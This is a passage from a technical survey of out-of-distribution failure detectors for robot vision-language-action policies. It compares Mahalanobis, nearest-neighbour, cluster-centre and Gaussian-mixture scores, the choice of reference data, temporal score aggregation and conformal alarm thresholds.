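| Policy and task | AUCPR by chance | AUCPR, one Gaussian | AUCPR, one per position | Worst AUCPDT | AUCPDT, one Gaussian | AUCPDT, one per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, Blocks | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
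| X-VLA, Drawer | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| X-VLA, Cups | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| X-VLA, Kitchen | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| X-VLA, Stack T | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| X-VLA, Mixer | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| π0.5, Blocks | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| π0.5, Drawer | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
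| π0.5, Cups | 0.31 | – | 0.58 | 0.69 | – | 0.52 |
| π0.5, Kitchen | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| π0.5, Stack T | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| π0.5, Mixer | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

(The comparison for π0.5 on Cups is missing because the paper gives conflicting values for it.)

Separate Gaussians did better than the pooled score in all 11 comparisons. The gain mattered most for X-VLA on Kitchen and Mixer. On Mixer, the pooled score had an AUCPR of 0.74, barely above the chance level of 0.66, while separate Gaussians reached 0.98.

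LLMD worked better on X-VLA than on π0.5, with an average AUCPR of 0.91 against 0.72. Some of this gap is because π0.5 failed less often, in 43% of rollouts on average against 53% for X-VLA. The policies also differ in size, in the number of cameras (two for π0.5, three for X-VLA) and in how the image features reach the part that generates actions, so the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

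The weakest result was for π0.5 on Kitchen, where the AUCPR was 0.62 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82. The interval for AUCPDT ran from 0.20 to 0.46, and the worst possible value is 0.47. Only the noise chunk a_0* changed between the three runs, so although fixing it removes random variation from one moment to the next, an unlucky choice can apparently make the score almost useless. On X-VLA, by contrast, the AUCPR intervals were no wider than 0.02 on any task.

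The rollouts also mix familiar and unfamiliar starting layouts, and most policies failed on the unfamiliar ones. A score that only detected unfamiliar layouts would therefore separate failures from successes fairly well, and from the first camera image, which would also improve its AUCPDT. Agia's box-closing experiment showed the false alarms that such a score can cause, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) also cautions against relying on unfamiliar observations alone. Seligmann and colleagues pool the results for familiar and unfamiliar layouts, so they don't show how much of LLMD's performance comes from detecting the layout.

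### Results in simulation

On LIBERO-Plus, LLMD reached an average AUCPR of 0.87 and an AUCPDT of 0.20 for X-VLA, but did worse for π0.5, with 0.64 and 0.52. It did worst for π0.5 on the Object tasks, which vary the object the robot handles, with an AUCPR of 0.43 and an AUCPDT of 0.66.

The gap is again partly due to rarer failures. π0.5 failed in 10% to 23% of rollouts, depending on the group of tasks, and X-VLA in 33% to 41%. An AUCPR of 0.43 on the Object tasks is still well above the chance level of 0.12. But LLMD also did worse than another detector on the same π0.5 rollouts, where the failure rate is the same for both. That detector used the entropy of 32 sampled action chunks, which measures how widely they spread, and had an average AUCPR of 0.73 and an AUCPDT of 0.43. Sampling 32 chunks was too slow to run on the robot in real time, though, so LLMD may still be more practical.

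### Learned scores on the same features

A Gaussian is a crude model of 1,024 features, so a more flexible model might do better. Seligmann and colleagues tested two learned scores on the same fixed-noise features. The first is random network distillation, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues used on observation embeddings. It trains one network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The score is the error, which is small on features like those in training and tends to grow on others. The second is logpZO, which Xu and colleagues used on the Square task. It trains a flow-matching model on the features, runs it backwards to turn a new feature vector into noise, and uses the length of the noise vector as the score.

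| Score | X-VLA: AUCPR | AUCPDT | π0.5: AUCPR | AUCPDT | Preprocessing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMD | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 70 |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 153 |
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 183 |

LLMD and logpZO have nearly equal averages over the six real tasks, but logpZO varied more from task to task. Its AUCPR was 0.88 against LLMD's 0.73 on Blocks with π0.5, but 0.78 against 0.97 on Stack T with X-VLA. The comparison slightly favours LLMD, because Seligmann and colleagues kept the published settings of the learned scores and changed only the input size. Running the policy over the fine-tuning data takes up almost all of LLMD's 70 minutes, and computing the means and covariances takes about three.

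On π0.5 Kitchen, the learned scores were just as sensitive to the choice of noise. The AUCPR interval was 0.41 to 0.88 for random network distillation and 0.32 to 1.00 for logpZO. The instability therefore seems to come from the features rather than the Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of score. When Seligmann and colleagues gave random network distillation the features from all timesteps with random noise, its average AUCPR on π0.5 dropped from 0.73 to 0.49, where chance is about 0.43. Its AUCPDT rose from 0.35 to 0.51, close to the worst possible average of 0.57. This is strong evidence for the fixed-noise features as a package, but it doesn't separate the benefit of fixing the noise from that of using only t = 0. They report the test for the learned score, not for LLMD.

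### Failures caught and missed

LLMD did well at detecting failures where the policy kept repeating a failed action or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene. Neither behaviour necessarily looks erratic. LLMD also tended to detect failures early, partly because it needs no smoothing over time.

The feature-distance score missed failures in which the features stayed close to the fine-tuning data while the robot kept changing its plan. VLA-FAIL's check on successive action chunks is meant to catch those, and an alarm from either score is enough to flag a failure. In some rollouts, both the features and the actions looked normal for so long that neither score raised an alarm in time.

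The results above cover all possible thresholds, but a threshold chosen in advance from a few successful rollouts can perform much worse. LLMD also needs the fine-tuning data, which the user of a published policy may not have, and a pass over a large dataset may take a lot of compute. Seligmann and colleagues add that VLA-FAIL has no formal safety guarantee and should not be the only protection for people near the robot.

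## Nearest neighbours, cluster centres and Gaussian mixtures

A separate Gaussian for each token position still assumes that the embeddings at that position form a single cloud around their mean. Demonstrations often involve choices that break this assumption. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right. Römer and colleagues also mention choosing which object to pick up first and whether to grasp from the side or from above. Each option can produce its own cluster of embeddings, with none in between.

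### Two ways around an obstacle

Suppose an embedding has a single feature, the gripper's sideways position as it passes an obstacle at 0. The gripper passes on the left in 100 demonstrations, with values centred on −5, and on the right in another 100, with values centred on +5. The standard deviation within each cluster is 1. The 200 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26, of which 25 comes from the distance between the cluster centres and the mean. The Mahalanobis distance of a value x is therefore |x|/√26, or about |x|/5.1.

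| Query | Mahalanobis distance | Typical distance to the nearest stored value |
|---|---|---|
| 5, the middle of the right-hand route | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8, wide of the right-hand route | 1.57 | 0.5 |
| 0, straight at the obstacle | 0 | 2.3 |

No demonstration went near 0, yet a query there gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance. Any threshold low enough to flag it would flag all the demonstrations too. The distance to the nearest stored value ranks the three queries correctly.

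The contrast is much weaker if the embedding has many other features. Suppose there are 1,023 more, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two demonstrations on the same side then averages 2,048, with a standard deviation of about 90. Moving one of them to 0 adds only about 24, which is well within that variation. Real features are correlated, so most of their variation usually lies in far fewer directions. Even then, a nearest-neighbour distance can only detect a gap that is large compared with the other variation between demonstrations.

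### The k-nearest-neighbour distance

To compute the score, the monitor measures the distance from the current embedding e to each of the N stored embeddings and sorts the results,

r_1(e) ≤ r_2(e) ≤ … ≤ r_N(e).

The score is either the distance r_k(e) to the k-th nearest neighbour or the average of r_1(e) through r_k(e). Computing it doesn't require fitting a model or inverting a covariance matrix.

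Like the Mahalanobis distance, r_k corresponds to an estimate of density. A ball of radius r_k around e contains k of the N stored embeddings, so the density near e is roughly

p(e) ≈ k / (N × volume of the ball).

A larger r_k means a larger ball and a lower density estimate, so a threshold on r_k is also a threshold on the estimated density. The Gaussian estimate depends on the mean and covariance of the whole reference set, while the nearest-neighbour estimate depends only on the embeddings closest to e.

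The distance itself can be Euclidean or cosine (1 minus the cosine similarity). Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the vectors. Dividing every vector by its length and then using Euclidean distance has nearly the same effect, because for two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 (1 − cos(u, v)).

Both versions find the same neighbours and rank queries in the same order by r_k. They can differ slightly when the score averages over k neighbours.

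### How k handles bad frames

Suppose the operator dropped the object and picked it up again during one demonstration, leaving three frames of the empty gripper in the reference set. The table compares an ordinary reach with a rollout in which the robot drops the object in the same way.

| Query | Distances to the five nearest | k = 1 | Fifth nearest | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reach | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
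| Dropped object | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 8.0, 8.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 3.4 |

With k = 1, the drop looks more normal than the reach. The fifth-nearest distance skips the three bad frames and shows the drop as abnormal. The mean of the five nearest distances does too, but less clearly, because the three small distances lower the average.

In general, k has to be larger than the number of bad frames that resemble each other. A two-second fumble recorded at ten frames per second leaves 20 nearly identical frames. Raising k to 21 would deal with them but would also penalise good behaviour that is rare. If operators showed a correct but unusual grasp in only three frames, it would produce the same distances as the drop and set off the same alarm. Choosing k therefore means deciding how often something must appear in the reference set before it counts as normal.

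### From image classifiers to robots

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced nearest-neighbour distance as a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to image classifiers. Others had already used nearest neighbours for anomaly detection, which treats all normal data as one class. Sun and colleagues normalise the features from the next-to-last layer and score each image by its distance to the k-th nearest training image in that feature space. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images.

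On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their detector also accepted an average of 29% of out-of-distribution images across five test sets, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the test sets, accepting 6% against 25% on one of them, but far worse on the other two, where it accepted 68% against 19% and 84% against 48%.

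The gap was wider on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Nearest neighbours accepted 55% and the Mahalanobis distance accepted 87%. With a training method that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, these rates fell to 38% and 63%. Sun and colleagues suggest that modelling each class as a Gaussian becomes less realistic as the number of classes and the complexity of the data grow.

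Normalisation mattered a great deal. Without it, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted about 99% of out-of-distribution images. Ordinary images tend to have longer feature vectors, which can put them far from each other even when they point in similar directions. For example, an ordinary image with a vector of length 20, at 20 degrees to a stored vector of length 10, is 11.1 away from it. An out-of-distribution image with a vector of length 2, at 60 degrees to the same stored vector, is only 9.2 away. After normalisation the distances are 0.35 and 1.00, so the ordinary image is closer. Normalisation may also explain part of the advantage over the Mahalanobis distance, since Müller and Hein found that it improves that score too.

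The best k depended on the dataset. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 images per class. The distance to the k-th neighbour worked about as well as the average distance to the k nearest neighbours.

### Distance to the nearest cluster centre

Storing every embedding takes a lot of memory, so some detectors store only a few representative points. Xu and colleagues adapted one such method, PCA-KMeans, from an earlier robot monitor by Liu and colleagues. It works as follows:

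1. Run the policy's image encoder over the demonstrations.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and keep only the coordinates along those directions.
3. Divide the shortened embeddings into K clusters with K-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the centres settle. Xu and colleagues use K = 64.
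4. During a rollout, shorten the current embedding in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to the nearest centre.

In the obstacle example with K = 2, the centres lie at −5 and +5, so the query at 0 gets a score of 5 and the middle of either route gets 0. But the distance to a centre ignores the cluster's size and shape. If one cluster extends 5 units from its centre and another only 1, a threshold that accepts all of the first also accepts points well outside the second. PCA can also discard the direction that reveals a failure, as it can with the truncated Mahalanobis distance.

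Xu and colleagues compared PCA-KMeans with eight other scores on four simulated tasks, both under familiar conditions and after the camera moved up 10 cm during the rollout. They rated each score on two accuracy measures, giving 16 comparisons. PCA-KMeans ranked in the top three in 3 of the 16 comparisons and never came first. A random ranking would have put it in the top three about five times. Their learned density score, logpZO, was in the top three 11 times.

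PCA-KMeans did better on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. It ranked in the top three in 7 of 12 comparisons and first in one, although these tests used only 50 rollouts each. Xu and colleagues observe that scores computed without a trained network tend to do either well or badly, depending on the setting.

Römer and colleagues also tested PCA-KMeans on three simulated and two real tasks, some with altered objects or starting positions. It raised false alarms on 76% of successful rollouts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag, was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for chance. These figures imply that it flagged about 98% of failures, but only because it flagged most rollouts.

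The results varied widely between tasks. On a block-stacking task with six valid arrangements of the blocks, PCA-KMeans had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, the highest of the seven detectors compared. That fits the argument for using several centres, though it is only one task. On a task where a mobile robot had to push a chair, PCA-KMeans had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and raised its alarms at the start of the rollouts.

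The threshold may be part of the problem. Römer and colleagues set it using the same successful rollouts they used to compute the centres, and they had only ten for each real task. K-means fits its centres to those rollouts, so new successful rollouts will tend to lie farther from the centres, and the threshold will be too low.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the reference set as K Gaussians, each with its own mean μ_j, covariance Σ_j and weight π_j (its share of the data):

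p(e) = π_1 N(e; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_K N(e; μ_K, Σ_K).

The usual way to fit it resembles K-means. The algorithm estimates how likely each embedding is to belong to each Gaussian, recomputes the means, covariances and weights using those probabilities, and repeats. The score is then the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest component,

d(e) = min over j of (e − μ_j)ᵀ Σ_j⁻¹ (e − μ_j).

Each component has its own covariance, so this score accounts for the size and shape of each cluster, unlike the distance to a cluster centre.

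Lee and colleagues' score for image classifiers has nearly the same form, but its groups come from class labels and share one covariance. A mixture finds the groups without labels, but each component needs more embeddings than dimensions for its covariance to have an inverse. With 1,024 features, ten components need over 10,000 embeddings.

The minimum distance also differs from the density p(e) because it leaves out the components' weights and sizes. Two embeddings that are each two standard deviations from their own component's mean get the same score. But if one component is five times as wide as the other, then in one dimension the density is five times lower at the embedding in the wider component, and this factor grows with each added dimension.

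Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, fitted a Gaussian mixture for a humanoid robot that restocks a supermarket shelf. The VLA GR00T N1.6 controls the robot, which takes bags of chips from a box, turns and puts them on the shelf. The team chose a mixture because a task can have several valid configurations, and a single Gaussian would flag legitimate alternatives as anomalies. The reference embeddings came from 81 demonstrations lasting about 51 minutes in total.

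Sala Sisó and colleagues take their embeddings from the encoder for the robot's own state, whose input is 17 numbers for the arm joints, hands and waist. The camera images don't enter the score, so if a bag falls to the floor, the score changes only if the robot's posture does. For each large distance, they also compute how unusual each joint is, which helps to trace the cause.

They used the score to diagnose changes in the policy rather than to detect failures. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round of further training that included the robot's own rollouts, then fell to 22% after a second. Their analysis indicated that the retrained policies had moved into regions that the human demonstrations barely covered, even though the combined training data still covered them. This is a plausible explanation for the drop, but the success rates are uncertain because each policy had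 only 50 trials.

Sala Sisó and colleagues show how to build a mixture score for a VLA, and argue that distance in this space predicts unreliable behaviour. They use the training data's distances to set thresholds for mild and severe deviations, and suggest that the score could "in principle" trigger requests for human help during operation. They report no recall, false-alarm rate or AUROC, so their study doesn't establish how well the score detects failures.

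### A nearest-neighbour detector that triggers recovery

In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) used a nearest-neighbour score to decide when a robot should interrupt its policy. The main task was to reach a door handle. Anomalies included a hand or object blocking the view and an arm straying off course.

Santhanam and colleagues took their features from a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer image network) rather than from the policy. They fine-tuned the network without labels on 3,700 normal images from the camera on the robot's wrist. It turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and the score is the Euclidean distance to the single nearest stored image. They set the threshold to 29.7, which gave the best balance of precision and recall on 692 labelled images, about a fifth of them anomalous. The threshold therefore depended on examples of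 anomalies, although they note that they could have set it using only normal images.

On a further 467 images, of which 96 were anomalous, the detector had a precision of 73.8% and a recall of 82.3%. It detected 79 anomalies, missed 17 and raised 28 false alarms, or 7.5% of the normal images. If the errors were independent, 30 consecutive normal images in a rollout would produce at least one false alarm 90% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because errors on neighbouring frames are rarely independent, but these per-image results still aren't comparable with the per-rollout results of other studies.

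After each alarm, the robot paused for a few seconds. If the anomaly persisted, it moved its arm slightly, and if that didn't help, it returned to a starting position from which the policy was likely to succeed. In 20 trials with deliberately introduced anomalies, the robot succeeded 15 times with this system and never without it. It paused 48 times in those trials, partly because of false alarms when fast motion blurred the image. Most of the failures followed undetected collisions with the handle.

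The same method had less effect on a second robot, which used the general-purpose policy Octo to put an object in a bowl. With anomalies, the robot succeeded in 48% of rollouts without the system and 60% with it, a difference of three rollouts out of 25. The policy could already recover from some of the disturbances, and the system could not prevent failures such as letting go of the object too early.

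A separate feature extractor makes the same detector easy to attach to different policies, as Santhanam and colleagues did here. It may also give better distances. Agia argues that CLIP's training objective produces a more structured embedding space, in which similarity is easier to interpret. However, the score measures how unusual the image is, rather than how unusual the policy's own representation of it is. A blurred frame might raise the score without affecting the policy, and a change that disrupts the policy might hardly alter the extractor's features. The robot also has to run a second network. On a laptop with a graphics card, the detector processed 15 images per second.

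### Comparisons on the same policy embeddings

*SAFE* compares these distances directly on VLA embeddings. Each score is the distance to embeddings from successful rollouts minus the distance to embeddings from failed ones, so unlike the other scores in this section, these scores need recorded failures. The nearest-neighbour scores average over 1, 5 or 10 neighbours. The table gives the AUROC on new rollouts of tasks that were in the reference data.

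| Policy and test | Mahalanobis | Euclidean kNN | Cosine kNN | PCA-KMeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| π0-FAST, simulated | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| π0, simulated | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| π0 reproduction, simulated | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Nearest neighbours and the Mahalanobis distance perform similarly on every test. The largest gap is 0.05, for OpenVLA, where the Mahalanobis result varied by about that much between repeated runs with different tasks. Euclidean and cosine distance give almost identical results, so vector length seems to matter far less here than it did for Sun and colleagues' image classifiers. The cosine version had a larger advantage on tasks missing from the reference data.

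PCA-KMeans was the worst of the four on every test, even after the researchers tried 16 to 64 clusters and 32 to 128 dimensions. On the real robot it was close to guessing. The researchers chose the settings of each score on the same rollouts used for the table, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, again using distances to both successes and failures. They counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came by the time the mistake became apparent. They measured the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, up to a false-positive rate of 40%, and rescaled it so that a perfect score gets 100. An uninformative score gets about 20 at most.

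On familiar tasks, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 67 over six test settings, compared with 63 for Euclidean nearest neighbours and 35 for PCA-KMeans. It led nearest neighbours by 13 and 15 points in two of the settings, and the gap in the other four was less than 3 points in either direction.

Neither study found a clear advantage for nearest neighbours over a single Gaussian, although the obstacle example suggests there would be one. Perhaps most failures move the embedding outside the whole cloud of successes rather than into a gap between clusters. The many other features may also hide the gaps, as in the calculation above. Both studies subtract a distance to failures, so their results don't show which distance works best when only successes are available. Seligmann and colleagues, who use only normal data, recommend the Mahalanobis distance for each token as a default, but they compared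 it with learned scores, not nearest neighbours.

### Storage and query cost

Because the two methods are so close in detection on familiar tasks, the choice between them may depend on memory use. A nearest-neighbour monitor stores N × d numbers, where N is the number of embeddings and d is the length of each, while a Gaussian needs about d². At ten frames per second, about 28 hours of demonstrations give one million embeddings. If each has 2,048 numbers stored at four bytes per number, the embeddings take about 8 GB and one covariance matrix takes about 17 MB.

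For nearest neighbours, the arithmetic per query also grows with the number of stored embeddings. Comparing an embedding with a million stored ones takes about 2 billion multiplications, whereas one Mahalanobis distance takes about 4 million. The ratios for storage and arithmetic both equal N/d, so nearest neighbours need more of both only when there are more embeddings than dimensions. With Santhanam and colleagues' 3,700 images, the stored features take 30 MB. A Gaussian mixture needs one covariance matrix per component, so ten components take about 170 MB.

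Podolinsky and colleagues measured the actual costs on their largest set of tasks, with embeddings of 6,144 numbers:

| Score | Memory (MB) | Time per step on a graphics card (ms) | On a processor (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 302 | 0.41 | 5.37 |
| Euclidean kNN | 3,056 | 13.19 | 368.83 |
| PCA-KMeans | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.055 |

The nearest-neighbour method stores about 124,000 embeddings. On a graphics card, searching them takes about a quarter as long as the 54 milliseconds GR00T needs to produce its actions. On an ordinary processor, the search takes almost all of the 400 milliseconds between action chunks. The Mahalanobis distance is fast enough to compute on either.

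Storing fewer embeddings reduces both memory use and search time. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images and lowered k proportionally, from 1,000 to 10. The share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the search time became negligible. That sample still contained about ten images per class. A random 1% of the embeddings from robot demonstrations could omit a brief but important moment, such as the gripper closing, and the monitor would then raise an alarm every time the robot performed that step correctly.

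## Choosing the reference data and setting the alarm threshold

The source of the reference set, like its size, affects what a large distance means. Some monitors measure distance from the training demonstrations and others from the policy's own successful rollouts. A few also store failed rollouts.

Demonstrations are the easiest reference data to obtain because they already exist. Seligmann et al. and Xu et al. both fit their scores to demonstrations and use successful rollouts only to set the threshold. Retraining the policy means processing the demonstrations again, but it doesn't require running the robot to collect new ones. However, demonstrations show how the operator behaves, and the policy behaves somewhat differently even when it succeeds.

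### How a successful policy drifts from its demonstrations

Suppose a policy moves the gripper 1 mm too far left at every step, but also corrects a fifth of any deviation it has built up. The deviation is 3.4 mm after five steps and 4.5 mm after ten, and it levels off at 5 mm, where the correction cancels the new error. If the task tolerates 8 mm, the rollout succeeds. But if the gripper positions in the operators' data have a standard deviation of only 1 mm, a feature that tracks the position contributes 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance D², compared with an average of 1 in the operators' data.

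A policy can also move more slowly than the operator, hesitate, or miss a grasp and try again. If the demonstrations contain few retries, a successful retry looks unfamiliar.

For a Gaussian reference, the effect on the baseline has a simple formula. Let the demonstrations have mean μ and covariance Σ, and let the embeddings from successful rollouts have mean μ + δ and covariance Σ_P. The average squared distance in a successful rollout is then

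E[D²] = tr(Σ⁻¹ Σ_P) + δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

Without drift, the average squared Mahalanobis distance equals the number of features. With 1,024 features, an offset of three standard deviations in each of 100 directions raises that average from 1,024 to 1,924. The squared distances of the demonstrations have a standard deviation of only about 45, so a threshold based on them would flag almost every successful rollout.

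The threshold should come from rollouts even if the reference set comes from demonstrations, because drift from the demonstrations raises the scores of successful rollouts too. If drift added the same amount to every rollout, raising the threshold by that amount would correct for it, but the amount probably varies. If D² averages 1,500 in some successes and 2,300 in others, the threshold has to be above 2,300, and a failure that raises a rollout from 1,500 to 1,900 goes undetected. A failure can even lower the score. If a feature is normally five standard deviations below the reference mean and a collision raises it by three, its contribution to D² falls from 25 to 4.

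When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel or changed its colour in tests on their two-armed robot, even the successful rollouts were often slow or jerky and scored higher than successes under familiar conditions. The altered scene may also have raised the scores, so this is only indirect evidence of drift.

### Using the policy's own successes

A reference set made from successful rollouts includes the policy's usual drift. Römer and colleagues used 50 such rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Their approach needs no access to the training data, but someone has to run the robot and check which rollouts succeeded, then do so again after retraining because the policy's behaviour may have changed.

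A small set can also miss valid behaviour. If a policy passes an obstacle on the right in 20% of its successes, a set of ten successful rollouts has an 11% chance of containing no example of that route. The monitor would then treat the route as abnormal. If a rollout succeeds by luck, for example after the object nearly slipped, the reference set will include the near miss as normal behaviour.

### Subtracting the distance to failures

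The distance scores that *SAFE* compared also use recorded failures. If E_succ and E_fail are the stored embeddings from successful and failed rollouts, the score is

s_t = d(e_t, E_succ) − d(e_t, E_fail).

The score is high when the current embedding is far from the successes and close to the failures. For example, if all the successes lie near (0, 0) and all the failures near (10, 0), an embedding near (10, 0) has a high score.

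| Query | Distance to successes | Distance to failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a typical success | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| (10, 0), a typical failure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (5, 100), unlike either | 100.1 | 100.1 | 0 |
| (−20, 0), unlike either | 20 | 30 | −10 |

The last two queries are the farthest from the successes, but the difference between the two distances makes one look ambiguous and the other look like a typical success, because novelty adds to both distances and largely cancels out when they are subtracted.

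For the distance to the single nearest neighbour, there is even an upper limit. Let f be the stored failure closest to e. The distance from e to the nearest success can't be more than the distance from e to f plus the distance from f to its own nearest success. Subtracting the distance from e to f gives

s ≤ d(f, E_succ).

No embedding, however strange, can therefore score higher than the stored failure that lies farthest from the successes.

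The Mahalanobis version has no such limit in general, but it also compares two explanations rather than measuring novelty. With a Gaussian fitted to each set and squared distances,

log p_fail(e) − log p_succ(e) = ½ [D²_succ(e) − D²_fail(e)] + constant.

The difference ranks embeddings by how much more probable they are under the failure model than under the success model, as a classifier would.

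Cancelling novelty makes sense for a VLA attempting a new task, where everything looks somewhat unfamiliar. But the score then depends on the recorded failures, and a new kind of failure may score close to zero. Recording failures also takes robot time. For its real-robot tests, *SAFE* collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks, 780 in total.

The labels are also coarse because every embedding from a failed rollout goes into E_fail, including those from before anything went wrong. Early in a new rollout, the embedding tends to have close neighbours in both sets, so the score stays near zero until successes and failures diverge.

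### Combining scores over time

A monitor computes a new score at every policy step and must turn the sequence of scores into one decision. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when any single score crosses the threshold. If the threshold is constant, this is the same as comparing it with the highest score so far (the running maximum). Another rule, used in the Sentinel baselines, adds up all the scores since the start. Römer and colleagues add up only the most recent w scores, using a sliding window.

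The three rules can rank the same rollouts differently. The table shows the highest value each rule reaches on invented scores, using a window of three steps.

| Rollout | Scores | Running maximum | Sliding window | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief glare on the camera | 1, 1, 1, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Robot stuck after a missed grasp | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Long but ordinary | 1 at each of 20 steps | 1 | 3 | 20 |

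The running maximum reacts most to the glare, which may be harmless. The window ranks the stuck robot highest, and the cumulative sum ranks the long, ordinary rollout highest.

Differences in rollout length can badly distort an evaluation. In the LIBERO simulator, a rollout ends as soon as the task succeeds, while failed rollouts continue to the time limit. *SAFE* points out that a detector that only counted timesteps could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one in its simulated comparison.

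Römer and colleagues compared a sliding window with cumulative sums and with the current score alone on their five tasks. Cumulative sums were sometimes more accurate than the window but raised the alarm much later, and they worked best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes. The current score alone was slightly faster than the window but flagged most successful rollouts. These results favour a window, although the researchers chose its length, from 1 to 50 steps, by performance on the same tasks. Seligmann's Mahalanobis score used no smoothing, so the best rule may depend on how noisy the features are.

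A cumulative sum can also delay alarms when used with the success-minus-failure score, which is often negative in normal operation. A long normal stretch builds up a large negative total, which positive scores from a later failure have to cancel before an alarm can trigger. *SAFE* tried each distance score with and without summing and kept whichever did better.

### A constant conformal threshold

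For a constant threshold, conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Collect n successful rollouts that are not in the reference set.
2. Compute the score at every step of each rollout, combining scores over time in the same way as during operation.
3. Keep only the highest value from each rollout.
4. Sort these n values from smallest to largest.
5. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and use the k-th smallest value as the threshold, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

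The procedure assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration rollouts and the new successful rollout could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent rollouts of the same policy under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. The new rollout's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. Whatever the distribution of the scores, the chance that it exceeds the k-th smallest calibration value is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

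Consecutive scores within a rollout are not exchangeable, since they depend on each other and on the stage of the task. Keeping one value per rollout avoids this problem and makes the bound apply to the whole rollout.

The first step is especially important for nearest neighbours. If a calibration rollout were also in the reference set, each of its embeddings would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. With k = 1 neighbour, the threshold would be zero and almost any new rollout would trigger an alarm. Fitted scores have a milder form of the same problem, which depends on the size of the dataset.

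The number of rollouts limits how low α can be.

| Calibration rollouts | Threshold for α = 0.05 | Bound on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No finite threshold | – |
| 20 | Largest value | 4.8% |
| 39 | Second largest | 5.0% |
| 100 | Fifth largest | 5.0% |

With ten rollouts, setting the threshold at the largest value only guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over rates from 1% to 10%, most of which ten rollouts cannot guarantee. Software can also set the threshold too low by using an ordinary interpolated 95% quantile. With 20 values, this quantile lies just above the second largest, which only guarantees a rate of at most about 9.5% instead of the intended 5%.

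The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When the threshold is the largest of 20 values, the actual false-alarm rate is above 10% for about 12% of calibration sets.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful rollouts. It sets no minimum on the share of failures the monitor detects, because the procedure uses no failure data. Römer and colleagues note that a similar guarantee for failures would require such data. A monitor that raises alarms at random on 5% of rollouts can meet a 5% bound while detecting only about 5% of failures, and one that never raises an alarm meets the bound but detects none.

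The guarantee also doesn't ensure that most alarms are correct. If 900 of 1,000 rollouts succeed, a 5% false-alarm rate gives 45 false alarms. A detector with a recall of 0.5 catches 50 of the 100 failures, so almost half of its alarms are false.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses its threshold, so if each threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate can be up to 10%. Römer's detector raises an alarm only when both of its scores cross, so its false-alarm rate is no higher than that of either score alone.

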